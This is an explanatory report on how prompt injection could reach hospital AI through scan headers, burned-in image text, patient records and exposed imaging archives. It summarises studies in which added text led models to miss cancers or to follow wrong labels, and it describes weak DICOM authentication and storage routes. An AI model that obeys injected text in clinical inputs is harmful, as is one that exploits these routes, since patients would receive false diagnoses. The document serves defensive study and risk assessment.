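# Medical imaging and records systems as routes for prompt injection into hospital AI

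## How scans and records reach a hospital AI model

Prompt injection is text that someone places in an AI model's input and that changes the output against the user's intention, by instructing or persuading the model. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from a file, email or record that the model reads, not from the user. In a hospital, the files are scans and patient records, and the models draft radiology reports, summarise charts or move urgent scans to the top of a doctor's list.

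Hospitals already have AI tools at many stages of radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, covers uses from choosing the right scan to passing on the findings. Report drafting is a newer use. In June 2026, the company Aidoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given Breakthrough Device Designation to a program that drafts report text for chest X-rays (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). A company release from November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports the same status for another drafting program. The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a device but does not permit its sale.

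These models take their input from much older systems. DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images, dates from a time when hospital networks had no connection to the internet, as the security researchers Huq and Alves explain in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*. It was designed for a network of trusted machines. In the conventional workflow described in *Creating a Medical Imaging Workflow Based on FHIR, DICOMweb, and SVG*, a scan such as a chest CT passes through six systems, which handle ordering, scheduling, imaging, storage, viewing and reporting.

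### The order and its messages

When a doctor wants a follow-up scan of a patient's small lung nodule, the doctor enters the order in the hospital's record system, usually with a line or two of free text giving the reason. The record system sends the order as a message to the radiology information system, the software that runs the radiology department's schedule. *Active Learning of the HL7 Medical Standard* (Noumeir, 2018) describes this path, in which the message carries the patient's details, the ordering doctor's name and the procedure.

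The format is most likely HL7 v2. HL7 (Health Level Seven) is a standards organisation, and the name also refers to its family of standards for exchanging health data. Version 2 is the older, still dominant member of that family. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* cites HL7's own 2024 figure that 95% of US healthcare organizations use version 2. The sending system writes the whole message as plain text in labelled lines. One line identifies the sending system, another the patient, another the test, and further lines carry results, which can be numbers, codes or free text.

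HL7 Version 2 defines the format of a message but lets the sending and receiving institutions decide how to transport it. The receiving software usually checks that the required parts are present, looks for a matching patient and returns an acknowledgement. These steps don't establish who wrote the message. The format has no authentication of its own, as TXOne Networks' *Health Level 7 Communication Protocol* (2026) points out, so security depends heavily on the surrounding network.

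Hospitals usually connect their systems through an interface engine rather than linking every system directly to every other one. The engine is software that receives messages in standards such as HL7 v2 and FHIR, translates them and forwards them. *A Generic Transformation Approach for Complex Laboratory Data* describes Mirth Connect, a widely used open-source engine. A technician sets up a channel from a source system to its targets and can add rules, written as short scripts, that change the content or structure of each message as it passes. A rule might fill in a missing department code or swap a test name for one that the receiving system recognises. The engine therefore needs write access to everything that goes through it. It also handles a lot of traffic. *Smart hospital* lists seven types of HL7 message among one hospital's main information system, its cardiovascular system and its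 image archive. These messages cover orders, admissions, results, documents and billing, with results and documents travelling in both directions between the main and cardiovascular systems.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's newer standard, works more like a website. A v2 system typically sends a message when something happens, whereas a FHIR application requests a particular item, or "resource", from a server. A resource might be a patient, a diagnosis, a procedure or a lab result. Release 5 has 157 resource types, according to NIH ODSS's *Key FHIR Resources*. MITRE's *Implementation Guides and US Core* explains how programs fetch resources individually. Applications with the right permissions can also create and change them.

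On paper, the usual checks are stricter here. HL7's *FHIR Security* calls for encrypted connections and authentication of users and programs, but leaves both to other software because FHIR "is not a security protocol". HL7 also advises implementers to validate all incoming data for content that could cause unwanted behaviour. This helps against malformed data and hidden program code, but an ordinary validator would normally accept a plain English sentence in a note field because it is valid data.

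According to Noumeir, a single institution commonly uses several HL7 versions at once. The order for the chest CT may well travel as a message in the older v2 format while an AI tool fetches the patient's earlier notes through the newer FHIR standard.

### The scanner and the DICOM file

The radiology system puts the exam on a worklist, which the scanner downloads. The technologist picks the patient from the list, and the scanner copies the patient and procedure details into the images it produces. *Scheduled Workflow*, a guide to connecting HL7 and DICOM systems from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), explains that this arrangement lets staff enter each piece of data only once, which prevents typing errors and keeps the patient's details the same everywhere. However, a mistake in the order, or a deliberate change to it, can also reach the images without anyone retyping it.

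At the scanner, the technologist usually confirms that the person on the table is the person on the worklist. IHE has a companion profile for handling unidentified trauma patients and patient mix-ups.

A scan produces a set of DICOM files, often several hundred for a chest CT, one for each slice. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) describe a hierarchy in which a patient has studies, a study has series, and a series has images. Each file joins the pixels to a header, a long list of text and number fields. The header holds the patient's name and date of birth, the referring doctor, the scanner's serial number, the scan settings and sometimes clinical notes. Many fields accept only numbers or fixed codes, but others take free text. Huq and Alves give the example of a study description, "CT chest for lung nodule follow-up", and the current edition of the standard,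 DICOM (2026), includes an optional field for "user-defined comments about the image".

Some machines and some people also write text on the image itself, such as a side marker, a measurement, or the patient's name in the corner. Radiologists call this burned-in text because it becomes part of the image's pixels. The DICOM header has an optional flag called Burned In Annotation, but it only records whether the image contains enough text to identify the patient and the date. An image flagged "no" can therefore still contain other text, and a missing flag doesn't show that the image has none.

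The guidance in DICOM (2026) on removing patients' identities requires software to remove burned-in text by changing the pixels themselves, because a receiving system may ignore a mask laid over them. Removing all such text may also delete useful manual annotations, a loss the guidance allows. A cleaner alternative is to keep the text separate from the pixels and have the viewer draw it over the image, as in the annotation module of DICOM (2024). Text stored this way reaches a model that receives a screenshot, but not one that receives only the raw pixels.

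Finally, a study can contain whole documents. Clinics often produce reports as PDFs or scan them from paper. The DICOM Standards Committee's *DICOM Encapsulation of PDF Documents* (2005) introduced a way to wrap such a file as a DICOM object so that the archive can store it next to the images, and the current standard, DICOM (2026), still has a module for this. The text of an attached document comes from its original author, who may work at a clinic in another city.

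### The archive

The scanner sends its files to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the server that stores and distributes a hospital's images. Other machines can send a PACS files to store, search it for a patient's studies, or have it send images on. Under the IHE profile, the PACS confirms that it has taken custody of the images, so that none are lost in transit.

The PACS may also correct or convert header data when a file arrives, for instance to make a patient's name match the hospital's register. DICOM has a field for the date and time of the last such change, according to the online copy of the standard published by the software firm Innolitics. New files usually come from scanners, the PACS itself, viewing workstations, AI tools and discs from other hospitals.

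When a machine connects, the PACS usually checks the name the machine gives for itself. Yaben and colleagues describe that name as a routing label, not proof of identity, and DICOM makes real authentication optional. The security part of the standard, DICOM (2026), sets no access policy and leaves each participant to secure its own environment before communicating with others.

### The AI model and the draft report

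Once the scan is complete, an HL7 notice goes out. In the platform that *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes, the AI software listens for this notice and then queries the PACS for the images and the technical details, which HL7 messages do not contain.

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes in full such a pipeline in live use at the University of Pennsylvania. The pipeline measures liver fat on abdominal CTs, but a chest CT could take the same route. The archive selects studies by billing code and a few header fields and sends them to an AI server over a private connection. The server then checks the procedure code again, examines the images to confirm that the patient received no contrast dye, and looks for slices of suitable thickness. Over 60 days the hospitals performed 3,178 scans that looked eligible.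 Of these, 2,697 reached the server, which rejected 1,706 on technical grounds and analysed the other 991. It returned results for 784 of those, and network errors stopped the rest.

These checks are thorough, and all test whether a scan suits the algorithm. That is probably enough for this algorithm, which outlines the liver and spleen and computes their average density. It cannot take instructions, so a sentence in the header could at most affect whether the program runs.

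Some models draft radiology reports. *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a commercial model that takes in a three-dimensional chest CT and produces a narrative description of the lungs, heart, bones and other regions. To determine whether a nodule has grown, a model also needs the patient's earlier reports. These may be stored in the archive or the record system as PDFs, structured documents or plain text, and products differ in which of these they read. If all of these inputs were enabled, a model drafting a chest CT report would receive the new images, some header fields, the doctor's reason for the scan and several years of text written by other people.

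According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, AI results return to the archive as structured reports, as outlines of organs or lesions, or, in some systems, as "secondary capture" images, which are essentially pictures of a result. Different tools may deliver their results for the same scan in different ways. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) opens with a chest CT for which one AI tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. One model's findings can thus already be in the archive when the next model reads the study.

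The draft report can come from a tool such as the one described in Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which collects the findings of other AI models and fits them into the radiologist's own template. The radiologist edits and signs the report, and an HL7 result message carries it to the patient record. This review is the main customary check on everything upstream, but some outputs are easier to check than others. At Pennsylvania, the radiologist sees the organ outlines laid over the scan and can tell at a glance whether the program measured the liver or something else. To check a fluent paragraph, the radiologist has to read the scan again. Once signed, the report becomes a prior report, available to the model that reads the patient's next scan.

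### How a vision-language model takes its input

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. As in any chatbot, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a common design, the image is cut into small squares. For example, a 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel squares gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. An image encoder turns each square into a vector, and a further layer converts these vectors to the same length and scale as the text vectors. Models for CT volumes can use small blocks instead of squares.

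The model then receives one sequence, v₁ … v₅₇₆ for the image followed by t₁ … tₘ for the text. From this it computes a probability for each possible next word of the answer:

p(yₖ | v₁ … v₅₇₆, t₁ … tₘ, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where y₁ … yₖ₋₁ are the words it has already produced. The radiologist's request, the header fields and the prior reports are all among the t's. A word burned into the scan is somewhere among the v's, and models that have learned to read signs and documents in pictures may pick it up. Nothing in the formula records who wrote what, or whether a passage is there to direct the model or only to inform it.

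Developers try to supply that distinction by inserting markers to show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplied documents begin, and by training the model to give the first two priority. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so. A well-written database program sends the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command, whatever it contains. A VLM has no equivalent protection because it processes instructions and data in the same calculation.

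Telling the model to ignore any instruction in the record would not work well either, because medical writing is full of them. "Repeat CT in six months" and "compare with the previous study" are ordinary in radiology reports, and a useful draft should take both into account. The model has to use the record to inform its answer without treating it as a source of commands, and the line between the two is a matter of judgement.

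### Prompt injection and its neighbours

Suppose a referral letter includes a line asking any software that summarises it to end with a rhyme, and the summary does. This is a harmless example of indirect prompt injection, because the user asked only for a summary but the model also followed an instruction that someone else had put in the letter. If the line were in a photograph sent with the letter and changed how the model handled the letter, it would be cross-modal injection, in which content in one type of input alters how the model handles another.

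An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change δ that an attacker calculates for an image x so that the model errs on x + δ while a person sees no difference. The change contains no readable text, and the attacker commonly sets a limit ε on how much any pixel may change. In the standard example, a classifier labels a photo of a panda as a gibbon after such a change. Calculating the perturbation takes mathematics and usually some access to the model or a similar one, whereas prompt injection takes only the ability to write a sentence.

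Altered clinical facts are false data in the place where true data belongs. If someone changes a patient's recorded height from 170 to 180 centimetres, a model that repeats 180 is working correctly, and a doctor reading the record would make the same mistake. TXOne Networks gives the example of a medication order that is changed on its way to the pharmacy, which can happen without any AI involved.

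Poisoned training data corrupts a model before it reaches the hospital. For example, if every training picture with a certain logo in the corner is labeled "wrist", the finished model may call any picture with that logo a wrist, even if it shows an elbow. This can happen when nothing is wrong with the hospital's own files.

Prompt injection and altered facts are the hardest pair to tell apart, because injection includes persuasion. A false remark in an old report might count as either. A workable test is whether the remark would also mislead a careful doctor. If it would, the fault lies in the record. If the doctor would dismiss the remark but the model changes its answer, the text has worked as an injection. This can happen without an attacker. A colleague may mark a pathology slide in pen for good reasons, and the mark may mislead a model. This is called incidental injection.

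## Three views of the danger and where they part

A pathologist's pen mark and an attacker's hidden sentence can lead a model to the same wrong answer, but they require different precautions. Some researchers see injection as a flaw in the models and want it dealt with before clinical use. Some, including people who share that view, expect ordinary labels and notes to cause more harm than attackers. Radiology's security specialists write mostly about break-ins, ransomware and theft, and treat AI as one of many concerns.

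### A flaw in the models

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) make the case most directly in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They got four commercial models to overlook visible cancers by adding text to the input, but their argument depends more on why the attack works than on how often it does. Because a model processes instructions and data together, anyone who changes the input can change the instructions. Clusmann and colleagues conclude that injection is probably a fundamental problem of such models and "not easily fixable".

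Existing safety methods don't help much, in their view. Short-circuiting, for example, blocks output that is harmful in itself, such as directions for building a weapon. A report of a normal liver is dangerous only if the liver contains a tumour, and a filter would have to read the scan correctly to detect that.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to its input at some point before it reaches the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many of a hospital's images come from outside practices, on unprotected discs or through servers of varying security. The hospital will then probably send them to another company that runs the model. Clusmann and colleagues add that hospital staff are overworked and cybersecurity is chronically underfunded. They list cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers.

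Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, found a similar weakness in ten models reading brain scans, even with text that human reviewers could not see. OCR, or optical character recognition, is the reading of text in pictures. Defensive prompts gave only partial protection. The researchers want developers to treat all text in images as untrusted input, as careful web developers treat whatever strangers type into a form. They want this safeguard in place before deployment, along with controls on where each image came from and a compulsory human check.

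Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a study of surgical video. They say that vision-language models mainly learn correlations between words and pictures, have no principled way to decide between the two when they conflict, and often follow the words. The team, which includes Clusmann and his senior colleague Jakob Kather, wants regulators to require tests against hostile input before a product reaches the market. They concede that "little evidence currently exists" on how common such attacks are. This doesn't undermine the demand for testing before use, but nobody can say how much harm the tests would prevent.

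Papers in this camp disagree somewhat about human checks. The oncology paper encourages hospitals to adopt the models as long as people verify highly critical decisions. Zhang and colleagues warn that having a surgical team watch the video display is not enough protection, because injected text can pass for a routine device readout. Both can be right, because a radiologist who rereads the scan checks the model's answer, while a surgeon who glances at the screen for anything odd checks only whether the attack is visible.

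### Ordinary labels and notes

In December 2024, several of the same researchers described deliberate attack as "thus far, a hypothetical scenario". Their paper, *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues), called clinicians' scribbles on pathology slides "a far more realistic threat" if models rely on the scribbles instead of the tissue, and the models they tested did so almost completely.

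They called attacks hypothetical on the grounds that no VLM was licensed as a medical device. This is a weak reason for ranking pen marks above attacks as a danger, since an unlicensed model is no more likely to harm a patient through one than through the other. It may also soon be out of date, now that the FDA has given report-drafting programs Breakthrough status.

A better argument for the danger is that slides are often marked in routine work, without anyone breaking in or intending harm. Pathologists write on them to record a tumour's stage or the number of cancerous lymph nodes, and about 18% of the slides sampled at five German institutions had pen marks.

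The authors also explain that a model would trust a label because labels usually record a pathologist's diagnosis and are usually right, which makes reading them a good shortcut. Machine-learning researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. The model may then justify its answer with a convincing description of tissue features it never used. Because labels are normal on slides, a wrong one doesn't look suspicious. The authors think this may be why telling the models to concentrate on the tissue didn't help, although an ethical reminder had made one model more resistant to deliberate injection. They suggest masking the labels before giving the slide to the model.

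Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found the same dependence on text in newer models reading chest X-rays. They are concerned with tired clinicians, earlier diagnostic assumptions and system errors rather than attackers. When they asked each model whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal and supplied clinical text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Each model's two scores add up to about 100%, which suggests that the models took the answer from the text both before and after the swap. When the researchers swapped the X-ray instead and kept the original text, both models still scored 82%.

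Irrelevant text did far less damage. The best models can apparently ignore it, but not a plain contradiction. With five unrelated earlier reports in the input, such as those on a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, GPT-5 dropped only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. Some weaker models lost more than ten points.

Restrepo and colleagues supplied contradictory text on purpose, and the pen-mark survey counted marks without recording how many were mistaken, so neither study shows how often the text is wrong in practice. Everyday errors will quite plausibly mislead models more often than attackers do, but these studies don't measure that.

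### Ordinary hospital security

In *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) argue that hospitals must protect the image archive together with the rest of their IT. They say some archives were found open to the internet because they lacked "rather basic" security. They consider ransomware particularly harmful because it encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Because many hospitals now keep data from several systems on shared storage, one infected machine with unlimited write access could damage the archive and disrupt other systems. They therefore want each user and program to have only the access it needs. The DICOM standard was slow to support this. Until 2004, it gave a workstation no way to tell the archive which user was asking for an image.

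None of this depends on AI, and neither does the harm an intruder can do. Building on Eichelberg's earlier threat framework, Yaben and colleagues list three kinds of attack on an exposed DICOM service: stealing data, falsifying or replacing records, and disrupting the service. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) cites two older demonstrations. In 2018 one team altered HL7 messages in transit, and in 2019 another both added and removed signs of lung cancer in scans. In *DIcom images have been hacked! Now what?*, Desjardins, Mirsky and colleagues warn radiologists that their systems may already be exposed to altered data.

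The other half of the argument is that a sentence that changes one patient's report has no payoff as obvious as ransomware's. Matt Jordan, who directs IT infrastructure at the American College of Radiology (ACR), told the ACR Bulletin that criminals use ransomware because it is profitable and can pay immediately, unlike stealing data to commit fraud.

In 2025 the ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published a joint white paper on security. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* quotes its statement that informatics systems, including AI, "can boost efficiency but also create weak points". Keen's *Radiology vs. ransomware* reports that when four of its authors spoke at SIIM's 2026 meeting, they spoke mainly about phishing, access controls, vendor contracts and recovery after an attack, and AI came up as an additional threat.

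The lead author, Po-Hao Chen, said there that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically, but also that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000. Without published data, the second claim can only be an impression. Imaging companies have suffered attacks, but according to Digital Health Insights, the criminals who hit SimonMed Imaging with ransomware in January 2025 entered its network through a vendor, not through a doctored DICOM file.

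None of these specialists denies that injection adds to the older threats. It probably does, because some people who can put text in front of a model can't do anything worse. An outside clinic, for example, can add a letter to a patient's record without being able to encrypt the archive or alter a scan stored there.

Ordinary security standards may also miss the problem. In a feature on radiology security, Hardner (2026) mentions that Rad AI's reporting software meets SOC 2 Type II, an independent audit of how well a company protects data over time. Such an audit is worth having, but a misleading sentence in a well-protected file could still affect what a model does.

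Some people expect attackers to change their methods. Andreas Ehrlund of the imaging company Sectra, in Diagnostic Imaging's *Cybersecurity and Your Images*, calls attacks that slowly introduce errors "the next horizon". At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo argued that generative AI shifts the risk from theft and confidentiality to integrity and trust (AuntMinnieEurope, *ECR*). He imagined an extortionist who corrupts a small share of a hospital's data and then sells the list of files the hospital can trust (AuntMinnieEurope, *When your AI reads the ransom note*). Generative AI would make the fakes easier to produce, but the scheme would work just as well in a hospital where no AI reads the scans. It is therefore a stronger reason to guard against tampering in general than to worry about injection.

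### Where the views overlap

Several of these people hold more than one view. The pen-mark researchers expect IT security to keep attackers away from the model's input, and Zhang and colleagues ask for secure connections between the surgical camera system and the model. The radiologist Brendan Kelly told the European congress how a phishing email led to the shutdown of Ireland's health service computers in 2021. Behrends reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that Kelly called this kind of mistake by far the most common way for attackers to get in. Kelly also called DICOM headers "a particular vulnerability" once AI reads them.

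The mechanisms overlap too. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that injection can result from a conventional attack such as tampering with a database. In those cases, the access control that stops the tampering also stops the injection. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) says that models accept false details in clinical notes as true. It proposes a defence that checks the clinical judgments in the record against the patient's findings and removes any that the findings don't support. This should work equally well on lies and honest mistakes, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

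The radiologist Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues separate threats inherent in AI from threats in the systems around it. According to RSNA's *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology*, they advise assessing the risks before deployment and protecting both the model and the systems around it. Budgets are limited, so a hospital may have to choose among testing its models against hostile text, masking labels and correcting old records, and restricting who can write to the archive.

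### Six questions

The right priority depends on six questions of fact. The table gives the answers that would support each view.

| Question | Injection is a flaw to deal with before clinical use | Ordinary labels and notes are the likelier cause of harm | Hospital security comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers write to these systems? | Yes, or they can add text before the data arrives | Seldom; staff write to them every day | Yes, mainly through weaknesses that ordinary security can fix |
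| Does the model read what they write? | Yes, including text that people overlook | Yes, at least visible labels and ordinary notes | Either answer will do, but "no" helps |
| Does it obey? | Yes, and newer models do too | It need only believe false statements | Either answer will do, but "no" helps |
| Does injection add anything to older forms of tampering? | Yes: it is easier, harder to notice or open to more people | Either answer will do | Little |
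| Who would do it? | Someone with a reason to change a result | Hardly anyone on purpose | Mostly criminals who earn more from extortion and theft |
| Do defences hold? | Not those inside the model or its prompt | Masking and better records work; warnings to the model do not | Access controls, monitoring and backups work |

If hospital models never received the added text, or reliably ignored it, injection would be little reason to delay their use. Pen marks would matter much less, though ransomware would be as serious as before. If injection gave an outside clinic or a junior employee new power over diagnoses, keeping intruders out would not be enough, because these people have legitimate access.

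The question about obedience covers both whether a model follows a command hidden in a scan and whether it accepts a false statement in a report. A model trained to refuse every command it finds in a patient's record might still accept a wrong diagnosis written there in ordinary clinical language. That training would largely address the worry about hidden commands but do almost nothing about the worry over labels and notes.

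## Can an outsider put files into an imaging archive?

To mislead a radiology model, an attacker has to get text or images into something the model reads, which for scans is usually the PACS. Thousands of DICOM servers accept connections from anyone on the internet, and researchers have repeatedly read patients' records on some of them. But injection requires adding a file, and there is much less evidence on whether outsiders can do that.

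### Why many servers accept strangers

Two machines begin an image exchange with a short handshake. The caller gives a name for itself and a name for the server it is calling, and the server accepts or refuses the connection. A server can refuse callers whose names it doesn't recognize, but these names are only routing labels. Yaben and colleagues point out that the names travel unencrypted and that any caller can use another machine's name.

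DICOM also has a real identity check. Since 2004, a caller has been able to send a user name, with or without a password, or a digital ticket issued by another system. *DICOM PS3.7 2026a* (2026), the part of the standard on message exchange, published by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), makes this check optional for both sides. A server that doesn't support user identities accepts the connection anyway and sends no confirmation, and the caller then decides whether to go ahead. The check therefore doesn't protect such a server from a caller who is willing to proceed without confirmation.

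Even a product that supports the feature may not check the credentials it receives. Under the basic identity profile in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), software has to accept a user name and passcode but "need not verify the passcode", and it may only record the name in the audit log. The feature is also not widely implemented, according to *User Identity Negotiation*, an undated page from DCMTK, a popular open-source toolkit for building DICOM software.

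DICOM has supported TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, since 1999, but *Web-Based DICOM Viewers* notes that the standard does not require it. Manufacturers rarely switch it on by default. Yaben and colleagues suspect that this is because each site would need a valid certificate. Certificates can also let each machine verify which other machine it is talking to, so sites without them miss that protection as well.

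After the handshake, most products let the caller perform any operation. The standard doesn't require servers to separate permission to test the connection from permission to add or delete images.

Opinions differ on who is at fault. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.1 2026c* (2026) makes security policy "the local administrator's responsibility". In 2019 the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, the industry body that oversees DICOM, called the standard's security provisions adequate and seemed to leave their use to individual sites, according to Digital Trends. This position has some merit, since the standard already includes every protection mentioned so far.

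But a small imaging centre will probably keep the default settings, so these matter more than what the standard allows. Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two viewers from five vendors on their own machines to check them. None of the products enforced authentication. Most started an unencrypted server automatically, and any caller that completed the handshake could use the full range of operations. However, one product checked names and network addresses by default, another accepted connections only from the same computer, and a third waited for the user to start the server.

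The researchers had turned off the Windows firewall for these tests, so a fresh installation is not open to outside connections until someone allows them. They describe exposure as "a misconfiguration away". When they took their findings to the vendors, most responded with resistance or scepticism, and some blamed their customers.

### Reading records and storing files

A server that lets strangers search for patients and fetch their images exposes private data. Storing new images is a separate service. A PACS has to offer it to some senders because scanners use it to deliver images, but a server can offer storage without allowing searches or retrieval.

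Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, counted these services separately. Of the 3,806 servers in the survey, 1,159 offered search and retrieval, and the other 2,647, about 70%, offered only storage. The storage-only servers are nearly useless to someone who wants to steal records, but they may be the better target for someone who wants to add text to a scan. The well-known figure from the same research, 59 million exposed records, measures how much strangers could read, so it is a poor guide to the danger of injection.

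A server that advertises storage might still refuse a particular file because it doesn't recognise the sender or can't match the patient. Yazdanmehr tested only ways of retrieving data on live servers, but the presentation did include a demonstration of tampering, in which a server accepted an extra image into an existing series. Anyone who later opened the series would receive the extra image along with the real ones. The attack therefore works on at least one server, but it is unknown how many hospital archives it would work on.

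Yaben and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark stopped even earlier, after their scanner had completed the handshake and sent a harmless connection test. They presume a server that accepts this test from an anonymous caller would let the same caller do other things too. This is reasonable, because their default installations in the laboratory behaved this way, but a live server may have stricter settings for storage than for a connection test.

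The gap is understandable. To test whether a server stores files from strangers, a researcher would have to put a file into somebody else's medical archive, where a clinician might come across it, and few ethics boards would approve that.

### What the internet-wide counts measure

Researchers have been counting exposed DICOM servers for about a decade. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* lists an early scan that found 2,774, of which 719 were completely unprotected. In 2019 the security company Greenbone could retrieve 24.3 million studies from open servers. When it looked again 60 days later, 11 countries no longer had any open servers, but the number of retrievable studies had risen to 35 million. In June 2021 the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, warned in *Picture Archiving Communication Systems (PACS) Vulnerabilities* that 130 health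 systems were exposing about 8.5 million studies.

The more recent totals are close, although the methods differ a good deal. The security company Rapid7 (2023) received over 3,600 replies to its scan, and Huq and Alves of TrendAI counted 3,627 servers at the end of 2025.

| Count | Period | Total | Source of the data | Treatment of decoys | Furthest step on live servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
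| Rapid7 | 2023 | Over 3,600 replies | Own scan of two network ports | None described | Requested patient data |
| Yazdanmehr | 2023, over six months | 3,806 servers | Own scans from several locations | Removed, method unpublished | Retrieved patient data |
| Huq and Alves | November to December 2025 | 3,627 servers | A search engine for connected devices | Removed after several checks | None of their own |
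| Yaben and colleagues | January to May 2026 | 3,979 servers | Own scan of five network ports, then two follow-ups | Removed by a published method | Handshake and connection test |

Rapid7 left out a third common port (a numbered channel on which a server listens) because sites mostly use it to send images. That made sense in a study of leaks, but an attacker needs to send images to inject prompts through them. Huq and Alves later found 30% of the servers in their study on that port.

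Decoys are a bigger problem. Security researchers run honeypots, fake servers that record what attackers do, and a scan can easily mistake one for a hospital. Yaben and colleagues found 6,646 addresses that seemed to run DICOM, then discarded 2,625 (39%) of them. Of the discarded addresses, 1,419 answered on more than three of the five ports, which real imaging systems hardly ever do. Another 1,194 left out a software identifier that the DICOM standard requires and that every viewer the team tried in the laboratory supplied. Of the remaining 4,021 servers, 3,979 accepted the connection and 42 refused it.

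Huq and Alves also screened for honeypots, but nearly 1,200 of the servers in their total, about a third, supplied no such identifier. The Danish rule would probably have removed them. Yaben and colleagues concede that systems other than honeypots may also omit the identifier, so the TrendAI total may need to be reduced by anywhere from zero to about a third.

While notifying vendors, the Danish team also learned of 147 honeypots that imitate OsiriX, a viewer for Mac computers. Huq and Alves count 526 OsiriX servers, 321 of them apparently running a version from 2009. Some of those 321 servers belong to hospitals or clinics that never updated the software, but some could be honeypots.

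The close agreement between the totals is therefore partly a coincidence. "A few thousand" is still a fair summary, though probably low, because the scans covered only the usual ports and mostly ignored web portals. Counts for a single country vary more. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 reachable systems in the UK, whereas Huq and Alves found 75 there a few months earlier. Rapid7 checked only that the systems responded, and cautions that a response doesn't necessarily mean a caller has full access to the images.

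In the TrendAI study, Huq and Alves report that 99.56% of their servers accepted a connection addressed to a default name. The caller gives this name to identify the server, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that these sites don't check who is calling.

Other scans suggest that more servers check names, though not very well. The Danish scanner could try up to five names, but it needed only one for about 81% of the exposed services. Yazdanmehr found 2,920 servers with no authorization and 758, or 20%, that required a name but accepted a default or common one. The remaining 128, or 3.4% of the 3,806 total, had strong protection, although the presentation puts their share at less than 1% and others have repeated that figure.

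Only five of the 3,627 servers in TrendAI's data, or 0.14%, used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Encrypted connections can run on other ports, so the true share may be slightly higher. More importantly, the figure covers only servers left open to the internet. Hospitals that encrypt their image traffic are less likely to be among them, so we can't use the percentage to estimate how many hospital archives in general use encryption.

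**Maintenance.** Yaben and colleagues checked the servers again in April 2026, and once more in May after reporting their findings. They estimate that up to half of the exposed services had received no visible maintenance over the five months, but it would be closer to the evidence to say that about half had disappeared by April and most of the rest didn't change. Fewer than 5% of the missing services came back. The researchers think most of them were temporary installations or had changed address, rather than having been repaired. Among the services that stayed online, only 87 showed signs of a software update.

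It is also hard to tell how many of these servers belong to hospitals, because many are on cloud platforms or ordinary broadband lines, where the address alone doesn't reveal the owner. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals, plus others to several clinics, and only one of the five hospitals was still reachable in May. Huq and Alves identified 334 organisations, of which 231 were in healthcare and the rest in education or government. Rapid7's 2023 scan also found veterinary clinics.

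Yaben and colleagues reject the idea that the unidentified servers hold mostly test data, because Yazdanmehr found over 16 million personal records on a similar number of servers. That finding is strong evidence that many exposed servers hold real patients' data, but weaker evidence about the 70% that offered only storage, since nobody could inspect their contents.

The servers that matter for injection are those that store a stranger's file, belong to a working clinic or hospital, and pass images to an AI model that can take in text. Their number is smaller than any of these totals. None of the counts measures the first or last condition, so quoting 3,979 as the number of hospitals open to injection would be wrong. The only hint about AI is Huq and Alves's remark that the 129 exposed servers on Google's cloud include some for research and machine learning.

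A stored file might also never reach a model. In the University of Pennsylvania system, the archive forwarded only studies with certain billing codes and header fields, and the AI server then rejected most of what it received. Those checks were meant to select suitable scans, but they would also stop many crudely made files. A hospital that can afford a report-drafting model is probably less likely than a small practice to leave its archive open, although this is a guess.

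### Flaws in the software

Most of the attacks described so far need only a server with loose settings, not a software bug, but bugs can let an attacker do more. Of the 3,979 servers in the Danish scan, 1,551 ran versions with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The team inferred this from the version each server reported and did not test the flaws.

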